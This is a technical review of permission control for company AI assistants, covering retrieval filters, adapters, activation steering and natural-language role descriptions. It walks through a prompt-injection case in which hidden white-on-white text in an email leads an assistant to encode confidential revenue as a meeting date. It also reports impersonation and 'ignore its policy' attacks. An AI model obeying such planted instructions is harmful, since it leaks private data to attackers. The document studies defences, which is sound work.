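| Price list: Felix, Sara | Price list, handbook | Felix, Sara | 2 × 2 = 4 |

A model for everyone can be trained only on the handbook, and a model trained on the memo can serve only Helen. The method also misses a model for Felix alone, trained on the salary table, price list and handbook, because no document has an ACL that names only him. That model's product would be 3, so missing it does no harm here. An administrator who already knows which people the model should serve can skip the search and collect every document that all of them may read.

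Microsoft offers an initial version of this method in Copilot Tuning, which lets large companies fine-tune models on their own data. Bhatt and colleagues do not report error rates from its use. The guarantee depends on the ACLs being correct and unchanging, and they leave mistaken and changing ACLs to future work. If Felix lost access to the salary table, he would also have to lose access to the model trained on it.

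Caches cause a similar problem without any training. The assistant's software may store answers to common questions. If Helen asks what senior engineers earn and Sara later gets the stored reply to the same question, no search takes place, so the filter never runs. The software can prevent this by storing the source passages' labels with each answer and checking them before reusing the answer. Memory that several users share needs the same check. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposal for governing companies' AI systems, would require every stored memory to have an attributable source, a version history and a way to expire or correct it. These are design requirements and do not show how often shared memory leaks in practice.

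### Answers that several people will read

So far the filter has checked the permissions of the person asking. Bhatt and colleagues consider an email assistant that drafts replies for Alice and can search her whole mailbox. Bob, the attacker, can send her emails but cannot read her mailbox or documents. Alice doesn't want to leak anything, and in one version of the assistant she reviews every draft before sending it.

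Bob emails Alice to suggest a meeting. The email includes text she cannot see, such as white letters on a white background, with instructions for the assistant to look up Project X's revenue in millions and propose that day of the month. When Alice asks for a reply, the assistant searches her mailbox, finds that the revenue is $7 million and drafts "Hi Bob, Sure, how about 7th May?" The date looks ordinary, so Alice sends the reply. Bob now knows the revenue, even though Alice had the right to read every passage the assistant retrieved.

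Checks on incoming text can miss the hidden instruction, particularly because Alice's manager might legitimately ask for the same figure. A check on the draft would have to recognise that a date stands for an amount of money. Bhatt and colleagues therefore call these defences probabilistic, but they give no success rate for the attack, so their example shows only that it is possible.

Their rule is that the assistant may use a document only if everyone involved in the interaction may read it. For participants u₁ to uₙ, the permitted documents are

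D(u₁) ∩ D(u₂) ∩ … ∩ D(uₙ)

where D(u) is the set of documents that user u may read. One person's roles still add up, but different people's permissions intersect. In our company, the assistant may use the staff handbook for any group, since everyone may read it. For the other three documents, the rule gives:

| People who will read the answer | Other documents the assistant may use |
|---|---|
| Helen and Felix | Salary table |
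| Felix and Sara | Price list |
| Helen and Sara | None |
| All three | None |

If Bob's email is copied to Charlie, the assistant also has to check Charlie's permissions. In a shared document, it checks the permissions of everyone who can read the document, because a hidden instruction from one co-author could otherwise make it use another's private files. The assistant may use a fine-tuned model only if all participants have access to it. If no such model exists, it uses a general public one.

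The assistant must leave the document out unless Alice reviews its drafts, in which case she can consent to an exception. Asking for her consent works better than showing her the draft, because a request to share Project X's revenue with Bob shows her what would be disclosed, which isn't clear from "7th May" alone. But if the assistant asks too often, she may start approving requests without reading them.

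The rule makes an email assistant much less useful. Bob is unlikely to have access to most of Alice's mailbox, so a reply to him could draw on little beyond their own correspondence unless Alice agreed to more. Bhatt and colleagues only propose the rule for retrieval, and their description of Copilot Tuning covers the selection of training documents and users. The rule also depends on knowing who will read the answer. If Felix joins a shared document a week after Helen's assistant added a paragraph based on the reorganisation memo, he can read that paragraph even though the access check was correct when the assistant wrote it.

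## Can permissions be trained into the model?

A retrieval filter controls which passages reach the model. It cannot split a passage that mixes open and restricted facts, and it does not affect what the model learned in training. Researchers have therefore tried to make the model itself enforce permissions. Some fine-tune it on examples of who may ask what, some keep separate weights for separate sets of documents, and some alter its internal calculations while it answers. These methods differ in how often they fail, and differ more in what a company must redo when its roles change.

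### One model that learns every role

Almheiri and colleagues fine-tuned models on questions labelled with roles. They arrange the roles in a tree and write r′ ≤ r when role r inherits the permissions of role r′. If S(r′) is the set of questions that belong to r′, then role r may ask everything in its access set:

A(r) = ⋃ S(r′), taken over every r′ ≤ r

The ideal model answers a question from role r if the question is in A(r), and otherwise always refuses. In our company, the HR director's access set would contain her own questions and those of the HR partner below her. This definition is exact, but S contains questions rather than documents, and nobody can list every possible question about pay. The model therefore has to learn from examples which questions to answer for each role.

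The experiments used two invented organisations with 20 roles each. In one, a chief executive supervises the other 19 roles directly. In the other, four department managers report to the chief executive, and each manages three or four staff. Some of the questions came from Dolly, a public collection of instructions and answers, which the researchers grouped by similarity and divided among the roles. This produced some odd rules, such as one that lets the chief executive, but not the HR manager, ask for the name of Amsterdam's largest train station. GPT-4.1 mini wrote a second set of questions to suit each job, such as a marketing associate asking about click-through rates.

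The researchers made four training examples from each question. Two paired the question with roles allowed to ask it, the lowest such role and its direct superior. The other two paired it with an unauthorised colleague and with a role that did not exist in the organisation. Each combination of organisation and question set had 6,000 training examples and 1,000 test requests. Of the test requests, 500 were allowed and 500 were forbidden. The forbidden requests included 300 from insiders with the wrong role, 100 from invented outsiders and 100 with a corrupted role code, such as "1..2" instead of "1.2".

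Some of the models only decided whether to grant a request, and others wrote the answer or the refusal themselves. These are the most accurate of each kind on each set of questions:

| Model | Questions | Insider requests granted | All forbidden requests granted | Allowed requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT Large, decides only | Dolly | 18.9% | 21.6% | 4.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, decides only | Synthetic | 25.2% | 28.9% | 2.0% |
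| Llama 3.2 3B, answers directly | Dolly | 26.7% | 24.6% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, answers directly | Synthetic | 30.0% | 26.4% | 5.5% |

The false permit rates reported by Almheiri and colleagues seem to cover only the 300 insider requests. The rates given here for all forbidden requests combine their results for each kind. For ModernBERT Large, that is 300 × 0.189 + 100 × 0.512 + 100 × 0.002, or about 108 wrongly permitted requests out of 500. Its reported accuracy of 90.0% also seems to leave out the outsiders and corrupted codes, and over all 1,000 requests it would be about 87%. The six models that answered directly gave insiders answers to 24% to 34% of their forbidden requests on the Dolly questions, and 30% to 50% on the synthetic ones.

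Insiders were much harder to catch than outsiders. On the Dolly questions, the LLMs that only made decisions refused at least 99.7% of requests from invented roles, but only 69% to 80% of those from insiders. A model can refuse an invented role because the name is unfamiliar. To refuse Sara, the sales manager, when she asks about engineers' pay, it has to classify the question as outside her role. A company's login already keeps strangers out, so the insider figure matters more.

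The format of the role also affects accuracy. When Almheiri and colleagues replaced codes such as "1.2" with job titles, average false permits fell from 26.2% to 18.8% and false refusals from 9.1% to 5.0%. But the models also refused fewer corrupted roles, 27% instead of 51%. In another test, users claimed to be the chief executive or told the model to ignore its policy. A Llama 3.2 3B classifier granted about 30% of these requests before training on similar attacks and about 13% afterwards.

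### Separate weights for separate documents

If one set of weights has learned everything, the model must decide each time what to withhold. Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025), in *Permissioned LLMs*, avoid this by training a separate adapter for each security domain, which is a collection of records that require the same credentials. Software looks up the user's domains and activates only the matching adapters. If S(u) is the set of domains that user u may access and W(s) is the set of weights trained on domain s, a compliant answer uses only

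W(u) = ⋃ W(s), taken over every s in S(u)

plus any weights that belong to no domain. Jayaraman and colleagues prove that their method meets this condition. Sara's version of the model would contain nothing learned from the salary table, so no wording could extract it. Like a metadata filter, the guarantee depends on correct labels and a trustworthy login.

Our company has four domains, because the handbook, salary table, memo and price list each have a different set of readers. Everyone needs more than one domain, which causes problems for the method. Jayaraman and colleagues first activated several adapters at once and averaged their effects, but performance collapsed with more than two domains. Merging the trained adapters into one beforehand worked better, although quality still fell as the number of adapters grew. The best results came from training a new adapter for each combination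 of domains that users hold, on the data from all the domains in that combination.

With n domains there are up to 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of domains. Our company could have 15, but needs only three adapters, one for each person. Ten domains could require up to 1,023 adapters, and each domain's documents would appear in the training data for 512 of them. Jayaraman and colleagues expect real organisations to use far fewer. *SecureLLM* (2024) had already reported that existing fine-tuning methods failed when users needed several silos of data. The hardest questions, such as how much the reorganisation would save in wages, require two silos at once.

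In *AdapterSwap*, Fleshman, Khan and colleagues (2024) trained 21 adapters, each on pages from a different website, and treated each website as a separate access category. For each query, the software ranks the adapters by relevance and skips those the user may not use. *AC-LoRA* similarly selects adapters based on the user's permissions and each adapter's similarity to the question.

Fleshman and colleagues tested access by giving the model the first half of a document and measuring how well it predicted the second half. They used perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely continuations the model chooses between at each step, so lower is better.

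| Base model | All adapters available | Correct adapter withheld | Two most relevant adapters averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 4.2 | 16.1 | 14.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 3.1 | 68.0 | 588 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.4 | 15.2 | 19.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.9 | 28.2 | 34.8 |

Withholding an adapter removed most of the model's memory of that adapter's documents. But for three of the four models, averaging the two most relevant adapters was worse than withholding the correct one. The software ranked the correct adapter first for only 69% to 81% of documents, so it may choose the wrong adapter and give an authorised user a poor answer. Perplexity cannot be converted into false permits or false refusals.

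Adapters are also an unreliable way to store facts. In an audit on short factual questions, *PermDoRA* (2026) reports that enabling its domain modules raised accuracy on questions about art from 0.5% to 16.3%, so an employee authorized to see an answer would usually still not get it. Retrieval would give the model the relevant passage, provided that the search found it.

### A secret signal in the prompt

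Another approach keeps all the knowledge in one model and trains it to release the sensitive part only when the prompt contains a signal. In *sudoLLM*, Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues add subtle, user-dependent biases to each query and train the model to give sensitive information only if the biases indicate an authorised user. SudoLM, a separate method, uses a secret key in the prompt.

The signal replaces a job title, which anyone can type. But the knowledge remains in the weights that serve everyone, so the protection depends on how reliably the model has learned to link that knowledge to the signal. If employees discover the signal, the company has to train the model to expect a new one, whereas it can change a leaked password in seconds. *PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang et al., 2026), which proposes a rival method, argues that this kind of training suits a single boundary between safe and unsafe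 better than many graded permissions.

### Steering the model while it answers

Each layer of a model represents every word or word fragment in a prompt as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* that the same question produces activations in different regions depending on the permission given with it. They use this difference to control the answer without any training.

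For each permission class, the software averages the activations of labelled example questions in a few middle layers. The average is the class's anchor. When a user asks a question, the software measures how far its activation is from her anchor. If the distance is small, the model answers normally, and if it is large, the system refuses. In between, the software adds a shift to the activation h:

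shift = α(c − h) − β Σ (cⱼ − h)

Here c is the anchor of the user's own class, and the sum runs over the anchors cⱼ of classes she does not have. The first term pulls the activation towards c, and the second pushes it away from the other anchors. Zhang and colleagues set α to 0.6 and β to 0.02. Suppose Sara's question has the activation (4, 2), the sales anchor is (0, 2) and the only other anchor, for HR, is (6, 2). The shift is 0.6 × (−4, 0) − 0.02 × (2, 0) = (−2.44, 0), which moves the activation to (1.56, 2), much closer to the sales anchor.

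Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 11,000 synthetic questions about five departments, using three models. Attacks that impersonated another role succeeded 8.4% to 10.1% of the time, compared with 28% to 31% when the access rules were only in the system prompt and about 90% with no rules. The method made answers 10% to 25% slower. For ordinary requests, they report a violation rate below 1%, but this counts restricted terms in the output rather than requests, and they give no rate for false refusals. They also expect the method to struggle where permissions overlap, which is normal in our company because HR and finance share the salary table.

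PERMIT, the method of Sun and colleagues, also changes activations but learns the changes from examples. It projects the activation h onto a small set of directions R that it learns for all permissions together, which gives a short list z = Rh. Each permission has its own weights W and b, which change z before the software maps the difference back:

h′ = h + αRᵀ(Wz + b − z)

The rest of the model stays frozen. The test data were medical-system documents for four roles, each with four permission levels. In one example, a user asks for a patient's personal details. The lowest level gets only a general statement that the visit concerned health, and the next gets age, sex and symptoms. The third adds the patient's name, and the highest adds contact details. All four answers come from the same record in the prompt, a mixed passage that a retrieval filter cannot split.

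| Method | Leaks, Llama 3.1 8B | Answer F1 | Leaks, Qwen2.5 7B | Answer F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No permission rules | 96.8% | 0.853 | 97.0% | 0.773 |
| Rules in the system prompt | 9.0% | 0.832 | 42.2% | 0.538 |
| ControlNet, an earlier steering method | 1.0% | 0.616 | 17.7% | 0.617 |
| PERMIT | 0.0% | 0.828 | 2.5% | 0.804 |

F1 here measures how closely the facts in an answer match those the user may see, not whether the system made the right access decision. The leak rate is the nearest equivalent to a false permit rate, but it counts only exact matches with a forbidden field. If the record gives a patient's age as 35 and the model writes "in her mid-thirties", this does not count as a leak. When attackers claimed administrator rights, PERMIT leaked in 1.0% of cases on the Llama model, compared with 14.0% for rules in the prompt. Sun and colleagues offer no formal guarantee and recommend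 the method as an addition to existing access control.

### What a change of role costs

In classical role-based access control, when an administrator edits a role, the next request follows the new policy. A model trained on the old policy keeps applying it until somebody retrains it, which can cause false refusals or false permits. If the company adds a payroll clerk role, the model will probably refuse all the clerk's requests, because models trained this way reject almost every role they have not seen. If the company stops finance analysts from reading the salary table, the model will keep answering Felix's questions about pay.

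| Method | Add a role | Narrow a role | Withdraw a document | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for all roles | Add examples, retrain, retest | Relabel examples, retrain, retest | Retrain if the model learned answers from it | About 300 examples per role |
| One adapter per domain | Edit a lookup table | Edit the table, or split a domain and train new adapters | Retrain one adapter | One adapter per domain |
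| One adapter per combination | Train an adapter if the combination is new | Train an adapter if the combination is new | Retrain every adapter that used it | Up to 2ⁿ − 1 adapters |
| Activation anchors | Compute an anchor, recalibrate | Recompute the anchor, recalibrate | Delete it from the document store | One anchor per class in each chosen layer |
| PERMIT | Write example answers, train | Rewrite example answers, train | Delete it from the document store | 1,056 numbers per permission in each chosen layer |

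Almheiri and colleagues leave changes to roles after training to future work. Training the model only on examples of the change would take less computation, but Fleshman and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on successive months of news quickly forgot the first month. The company would therefore have to retrain on the full set of examples. It would also have to test every role again, because all roles share the same weights. Retraining could change the error rates even if the policy stayed the same. ModernBERT Large's false permit rate had a standard deviation of 8.1 percentage points across random starting points and the two organisations.

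Adapters handle some changes well. Suppose the company splits its finance analysts into payroll analysts, who read the salary table, and pricing analysts, who read the price list. With one adapter per domain, an administrator only edits the lookup table. With one per combination, the payroll analysts need a new adapter trained on the handbook and salary table, but the pricing analysts can use Sara's. A rule that splits a domain takes more work. If finance may no longer see directors' pay, Felix can't use the salary adapter, and the company has to divide the salary table and train an adapter on each part.

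Separate adapters are most useful when a document has to be withdrawn. Fleshman and colleagues deleted documents and retrained only the affected adapter, which took up to 80 times less compute than fine-tuning on the whole collection. Mistral's perplexity on the deleted documents rose from 1.4 to 15.4.

Steering adds little to the size of the model. PERMIT needs 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 shared numbers for the Llama model, plus 32² + 32 = 1,056 for each permission. For the 4,000 roles of our enlarged company, that would be about 4.4 million numbers, or 0.05% of the model. But Sun and colleagues used about 3,000 question-and-answer pairs per permission level, and at that rate 4,000 roles would need 12 million pairs. They trained all permissions together in about two hours and did not test whether a new permission could reuse the shared directions.

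Anchors need fewer examples, but the formula for the shift becomes unbalanced as classes are added, because each new class adds a push with a weight of 0.02 while the pull stays at 0.6. With five departments, the four pushes have a total weight of 0.08. Their total equals the pull at 31 classes and reaches about 80 at 4,000. The company would have to retune the method as it added roles, and Zhang and colleagues did not test it with more than five classes.

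### When training is the right choice

Training suits material that everyone who uses the model may read, which satisfies Bhatt and colleagues' rule. The company can fine-tune a model on its handbook, product names and house style without involving permissions.

It also suits a few large bodies of knowledge whose boundaries rarely change, such as clearance levels revised once in several years. In AdapterSwap's tests, each adapter covered more than 50 million words and word fragments on average, far more than a prompt can hold. The company could keep one adapter per level, have ordinary software choose the adapter based on the user's login, and use retrieval for recent documents and exact figures.

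Prohibitions that apply to everyone are easier to train than role permissions. Almheiri and colleagues added training examples on subjects that no employee was allowed to ask about, such as weapons and politics, and the model refused over 99% of new questions on those subjects. However, its accuracy on ordinary requests fell from 92% to 84% on one of the four datasets.

A trained classifier can also serve as a second check behind a metadata filter, to catch documents with the wrong label. Suppose employees ask 10,000 questions a day and 20 of them would expose something through a labelling mistake. If ModernBERT Large's error rates held, and its errors were unrelated to the labelling mistakes, it would stop about 16 of the 20. It would also refuse about 470 legitimate questions. A company might accept that refusal rate only for its most sensitive subjects, such as a planned takeover, so it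 would need to limit the classifier to them.

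## Can a role be a paragraph of text that is edited without retraining?

When a company stops finance analysts from seeing salaries, any model that learned the old rule needs more training. A natural-language role avoids this by keeping the rule outside the model's weights. An administrator writes a paragraph describing what the role covers, software puts it in the prompt, and the model interprets it for each request. The paragraph for Felix, our finance analyst, might read: "Finance analysts prepare budgets and monitor costs. They may learn about salaries and customer discounts, but not about plans to reorganise departments."

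To withdraw access to salary information, the administrator deletes "salaries and" from the role's text, and the change applies to Felix's next question. The text also covers documents that nobody has labelled yet, which helps a company whose staff create 2,000 a day. But the company relies on the model to change only the decisions the administrator had in mind. ARBITER, which Lorenzo and colleagues published in December 2025, implements this idea.

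### What ARBITER does with a role description

A question passes through five stages:

1. An input filter decides whether someone in the user's role may ask it.
2. The software adds the role to the question, embeds the combined text and searches for similar passages.
3. A language model writes an answer from the passages and its own knowledge.
4. A fact checker compares the answer with the passages and replaces unsupported text with a standard reply.
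5. An output filter decides whether someone in the user's role may see the answer.

One model does both the filtering and the writing. It runs on the company's own computers, because Lorenzo and colleagues assume that companies will not send private documents to an outside provider. The fact checker comes from an existing software library and uses a separate fine-tuned model. It does not consider roles, so editing a role doesn't affect it. Adding the role to the search makes suitable passages more likely to come up but doesn't exclude any others. Most of the access control therefore happens in the two filters.

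The input filter uses the descriptions of all the roles to work out which roles a question could come from, then checks whether the user's role is among them. Its prompt instructs the model to assign a specific question to the most fitting role and a general question to every relevant role, and includes three worked examples (few-shot examples).

This procedure tests who would plausibly ask a question, which can differ from who is allowed to know the answer. Any worried employee might ask which jobs the reorganisation will cut. A model that followed the instructions could treat this as a general question, assign it to every role and grant Sara access.

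Shared permissions can cause the opposite error. "Who is due a pay rise?" sounds like a question from HR, so the model may assign it to the HR partner alone and refuse Felix, although he is allowed to read the salary table. Because all the descriptions share one prompt, editing one role can also change decisions about another. If an administrator adds pay rises to the HR partner's description, the model may assign more pay questions to HR alone and refuse Felix more often, although his description is unchanged. In classical RBAC, adding a permission to one role takes nothing away from the others.

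### The test on Dungeons & Dragons

Real company data is usually confidential, so Lorenzo and colleagues tested ARBITER on Dungeons & Dragons, a fantasy game in which each class of character, such as wizard or cleric, can cast certain spells. The classes served as roles. The documents were 603 spell descriptions from a public website, each labelled with the classes that can cast the spell. With help from GPT-4o, the researchers wrote 389 queries, 261 that the system should block and 128 that it should allow. Some queries named a spell, and others described an effect, such as healing allies.

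Lorenzo and colleagues tested ARBITER with four openly available models. They compared it with a metadata filter that matched the user's role exactly against each spell's labels, then passed the permitted documents to the same model. With Qwen2.5-14B, the best of the four, ARBITER reached 85% accuracy and an F1 of 0.89, compared with 91% and 0.93 for the metadata filter. They describe ARBITER's performance as close to that of traditional access control.

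The two error rates give a less favourable picture. Refusing is the positive class, so ARBITER's recall of 0.91 means that about 9% of the 261 forbidden queries, or 24, got through. The metadata filter's recall of 0.98 means that about 5 did. ARBITER correctly refused the other 237 or so, and dividing by its precision of 0.87 gives 273 refusals in total. About 35 of those were wrong, which is 28% of the 128 allowed queries. The same calculation for all four models gives:

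| Model | False permits, ARBITER | False permits, metadata filter | False refusals, ARBITER | False refusals, metadata filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24 (9%) | 5 (2%) | 35 (28%) | 32 (25%) |
| Phi4-14B | 31 (12%) | 18 (7%) | 37 (29%) | 21 (16%) |
| DeepSeek-r1 | 26 (10%) | 3 (1%) | 59 (46%) | 39 (30%) |
| Llama3.1-8B | 18 (7%) | 5 (2%) | 81 (63%) | 25 (20%) |

The published figures are rounded, so each count could be off by about three. For Qwen2.5-14B, the two systems differ by only six points in accuracy but nearly fivefold in false permits, because both wrongly refused about the same number of queries.

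The F1 scores are also less impressive than they look. A system that refused every query would have a precision of 261/389 = 0.67, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.80. With Llama3.1-8B, ARBITER had an F1 of 0.83 while refusing almost two-thirds of the queries it should have answered.

The metadata filter let some forbidden queries through because the model had learned about the game in training. In one example, a paladin asks about the Conjure Animals spell, and the model answers from its training even though the filter withholds the document. The model could not do this with our company's unpublished salary table, so the filter would probably make fewer false permits there. ARBITER would still make any errors that came from misjudging the question. Many of the false refusals may come from the search, which discards passages below a similarity of 0.5 even when they contain the answer.

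Lorenzo and colleagues also ran ARBITER with only one of its filters switched on. Each cell below gives the false permit rate, then the false refusal rate:

| Model | Input filter only | Output filter only | Both filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 40% / 25% | 13% / 29% | 9% / 28% |
| Phi4-14B | 23% / 32% | 32% / 17% | 12% / 29% |
| DeepSeek-r1 | 15% / 52% | 56% / 33% | 10% / 46% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 17% / 48% | 21% / 45% | 7% / 63% |

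Judging by the published F1 and accuracy, roughly 70% to 80% of forbidden queries got through with neither filter. Far fewer got through with both, but still more than if the two filters had erred independently. With Qwen2.5-14B, 9% passed both filters, while independent errors would have let through only 0.40 × 0.13 = 5%. The other three models also let through more than independent errors would. This isn't surprising, since the same model interprets the same role descriptions both times. Qwen2.5-14B was much better at judging answers than questions, and DeepSeek-r1 was the reverse, so a company might do better with a different model for each filter.

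### Where else the policy is written

One sample query in the ARBITER paper has a sorcerer asking about the spell Lightning Bolt, and Lorenzo and colleagues label it as a request to block. The right label is "allow", because sorcerers can cast Lightning Bolt according to both Dungeons and Dragons Wiki's *SRD5:Lightning Bolt* and Wargamer's *DnD Lightning Bolt 5e spell guide*. Lorenzo and colleagues also say the metadata filter failed here because the search did not find the spell's document, but that is a failure only if the sorcerer was entitled to an answer. The mistake may be limited to the example. If the test set also contains it, the scoring counted a correct answer as a false permit. One wrong label out of 389 would hardly change the results, but it is a reason to check the others.

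A similar mistake in the input filter's prompt matters more. In one worked example, a warlock asks about Invisibility, and the answer is no because the example treats the question as one for wizards, sorcerers and bards. Roll20's *Invisibility* and Wargamer's *Invisibility 5e* list warlocks among the classes that can learn the spell. The filter receives this wrong rule with every question it judges, so it could wrongly refuse warlocks.

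The worked examples repeat part of the policy, so editing a role also means finding every example that mentions it. Suppose our company's prompt included an example in which a finance analyst asks about engineers' pay and is allowed to see it. If the administrator deleted "salaries and" from the finance paragraph but left the example, the model would receive contradictory instructions.

The descriptions also leave out much of the policy. ARBITER describes wizards as able to use nearly any type of magic and adapt "to any situation". Yet in one sample query, the system is supposed to refuse a wizard who asks about the healing spell Cure Wounds. The description does not exclude healing, so the model has to infer the restriction from the other descriptions or from what it learned about the game in training.

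Lorenzo and colleagues chose the game partly because public models know its rules, which let them see whether a model leaked information from memory. This also means the test cannot show how much the models relied on the role descriptions. No model has learned in training who may see our company's reorganisation memo, so our role descriptions would have to be much more specific.

ARBITER's design allows fast role updates, but Lorenzo and colleagues did not edit any role description and measure the system again, so their test does not show that such updates work. They also did not measure speed or test inherited roles or time-limited access.

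### LLMAC learns its rules in training

Zisad and Hasan's LLMAC system, published in February 2026, also uses a language model to make access decisions, but it does not use natural-language roles. It reached 98.5% accuracy on its homework-review test. Zisad and Hasan took seven policies from earlier research by Park and colleagues, including the rule that nobody may grade homework until it has two reviews. Software generated 10,000 example requests from these policies, each with the correct decision and a short explanation. Zisad and Hasan then fine-tuned Mistral 7B on a tenth of the examples, using an adapter. In the sample decisions, the model receives only the user, the action and the piece of homework, without the policies. To require three reviews instead of two, an administrator would have to generate new examples and train the model again.

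The accuracy figure also needs care. The published accuracies of LLMAC and its three baselines are all multiples of 0.5%, which suggests 200 test requests and three errors by LLMAC. All of the errors were on requests to replace homework, where it was right on 92.1%, or 35 of 38. The reported precision and recall fit if 29 requests should have been allowed, 171 should have been refused, and LLMAC wrongly refused three. Averaged over the two kinds of decision:

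- recall = (26/29 + 171/171) / 2 = 0.948
- precision = (26/26 + 171/174) / 2 = 0.991

Both match the published figures. On this reading, the false refusal rate was 3/29 = 10% and the false permit rate was 0/171. The results for each action suggest that the 29 allowed requests were 26 uploads, which the policies let everyone make, and three replacements. If so, a rule that allowed every upload and refused everything else would also have scored 98.5%. The reconstruction would also explain the RBAC baseline's strange score of 14.5%, since a system that allowed everything would be right on 29 of 200 requests.

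These counts come from rounded figures, and other test sets could fit them. But a test this lopsided would give little evidence that the model had learned the more complicated rules. LLMAC's explanations don't prove that it learned them either. In one sample decision, it denies a user permission to grade homework because the homework needs two reviews, although the file's name suggests that it already has them.

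### Describing what is out of scope

Uber uses written boundaries for its customer-facing assistants. The system, described in *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026), checks both the user's message and the assistant's reply against two lists, one of the kinds of request the assistant should handle and one of those it should reject. With only the list of allowed requests, the system refused too many legitimate ones, because nobody can think of every reasonable request in advance. Where the two lists overlap, the software finds the conflict so that each kind of request ends up under one rule.

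On Pal and colleagues' own benchmark, the system had a false approval rate of 4.7%, compared with 25.0% for a generic LLM-based filter. The assistant has one boundary for all customers, so the test does not show how well such a system would distinguish Felix from Sara. The two lists could still improve role descriptions. For example, ARBITER's wizard paragraph has no exclusions, and a sentence about healing spells would have removed the need to guess.

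Pal and colleagues also run the filter in "shadow mode", in which it makes decisions about real requests without enforcing them. They use this to find legitimate requests that their lists do not yet cover.

### What happens after an edit

The closest thing to a test of edited roles is in *Jev-Guard* (2026). Hu, Jing and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to classify an AI agent's actions, such as sending a file to someone outside the company, under written rules. They then froze the model's weights and edited five kinds of rule, about recipients, publication, storage region, retention and security authorisation. For each kind, they tested six actions whose right decision changed (targets) and six whose right decision stayed the same (controls).

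The model judges separately whether each action complies with the rule and whether it is safe.

| Verdict | Targets correct | Controls correct |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant or violation | 21 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Safe or unsafe | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 |

The model's compliance verdict missed some edits. When Hu and colleagues shortened a retention limit from 90 days to 30, the model still classed all six target actions as compliant. These would have been false permits if the compliance verdict had controlled access. The same model's safety verdict correctly classed all six as unsafe, but it also classed six legal 14-day actions as unsafe, which would have been false refusals.

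Changes to categories were harder. When Hu and colleagues split one category into finer ones, the model classified 20 of 24 actions correctly, but it got all four of the actions that needed the new distinction wrong. For instance, it classed reading a password file as harmless instead of as the new "password file access". Splitting the finance analyst role into payroll analysts and pricing analysts is a similar kind of edit. A model could score 83% overall even if the split had no effect on the requests it was meant to change. Even reversing the order of the categories, with no change in meaning, reduced correct decisions from 23 to 18.

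Hu and colleagues acknowledge that these tests are small. They also use a separate check, which does not read the edited rules, to decide whether the agent may act. The edited rules therefore did not control any access, and the results are evidence only about how a model interprets an edit.

Deleting a rule can be as unreliable as tightening one. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) gave models a list of rules and material that broke at least one of them, then removed only the broken rules, so that the right verdict changed to "safe". Qwen3-4B changed its verdict correctly in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned in writing first. DynaGuard-8B, a model trained specifically to apply written policies, did so in only 36%. Similarly, a company might delete the clause about reorganisations from Felix's paragraph and find that the assistant still refuses him.

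Li and colleagues conclude that the models rely on the position of the rules in the list and on a general sense of what is harmful, acquired in training. When they shuffled the rules, DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%. *SingGuard* (2026) similarly warns that a model may not adapt to a new policy in its prompt. It proposes training the model on the same material under different rules and recalculating the right answer each time, since narrowing or widening a rule can change whether an item is forbidden. A company may therefore need to train a model once to follow whatever rules it is given, but would not have to retrain it for each new role.

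Most of these models are small, with between 2 and 14 billion weights, and larger ones may follow edits more closely. The next section covers how reliably models apply unedited written rules.

### Many roles in one prompt

ARBITER's sample role descriptions average about 35 words. For the 4,000 roles of our enlarged company, the input filter would need about 140,000 words of descriptions in every prompt. This would be slow and expensive, and the models would have to find the few relevant lines among thousands.

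Hu and colleagues tested one way around this. Their model first chooses which of 73 written policies applies to an action, then classifies the action under that policy alone. This took 205 milliseconds on average, compared with 725 when they put all 73 policies in the prompt. But the faster method passed 27 of 50 unsafe actions, while the long prompt passed 11. The long prompt wrongly flagged 7 of 36 safe actions, compared with 1 for the faster method. These rates are rough because there were so few cases.

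An assistant for employees can use a simpler method, because the login already identifies the user's role. The software could include only that role's paragraph in the prompt and ask the model whether it covers the question. The prompt would stay short however many roles the company had, and an edit to the HR paragraph could not change decisions about Felix. However, the model could not compare roles, which may help it when a description is vague.

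### The missing experiment

A test of natural-language roles would edit one role and measure both its own decisions and those of the others. Suppose the administrator removes salaries from the finance analyst's paragraph. Four groups of requests are enough to separate the possible failures:

| Request | Right decision before | Right decision after | Failure after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felix asks about pay | Answer | Refuse | False permit: the edit had no effect |
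| Felix asks about discounts | Answer | Answer | False refusal: the edit removed too much |
| Helen asks about pay | Answer | Answer | False refusal: the edit affected another role |
| Sara asks about pay | Refuse | Refuse | False permit: the edit affected another role |

A request should count as correct only if the model makes the right decision both before and after the edit. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) scores image filters in a similar way, testing the same image under two policies that require different decisions. If only the decisions after the edit were scored, a model that always refused Felix's pay questions would look perfect, although it had ignored both versions of his paragraph.

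Because models are sensitive to wording, some decisions will change even if an edit leaves the paragraph's meaning the same. The experiment should therefore include a third version that rewords the original without changing its meaning. If 3% of Helen's pay questions get a different decision after the rewording and 4% after the real edit, the real edit probably had little effect on her role.

The policy must not be predictable from the model's training data. An invented company could assign permissions at random, so that sales managers may see salaries and HR partners may not. The Dungeons & Dragons test could change the game's rules, for instance by letting clerics cast Fireball. If the system still refused clerics, it would be applying the standard rules it learned in training instead of the changed ones.

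The experiment should also test the edit with and without matching changes to the worked examples, and compare a prompt containing every role with one containing only the user's role. The baseline would be a metadata filter with the same change applied. Its errors should come only from wrong labels and from the search, but an administrator would have to update the label on every passage about pay.

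The number of forbidden requests tested matters because false permits may be rare. A system with a false permit rate of 1% has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of making no errors on 300 forbidden requests, so a clean result on 300 is fairly good evidence that the rate is below 1%. A clean result on 30, like that of Jev-Guard's safety verdict on its targets, only shows that the rate is probably below 10%.

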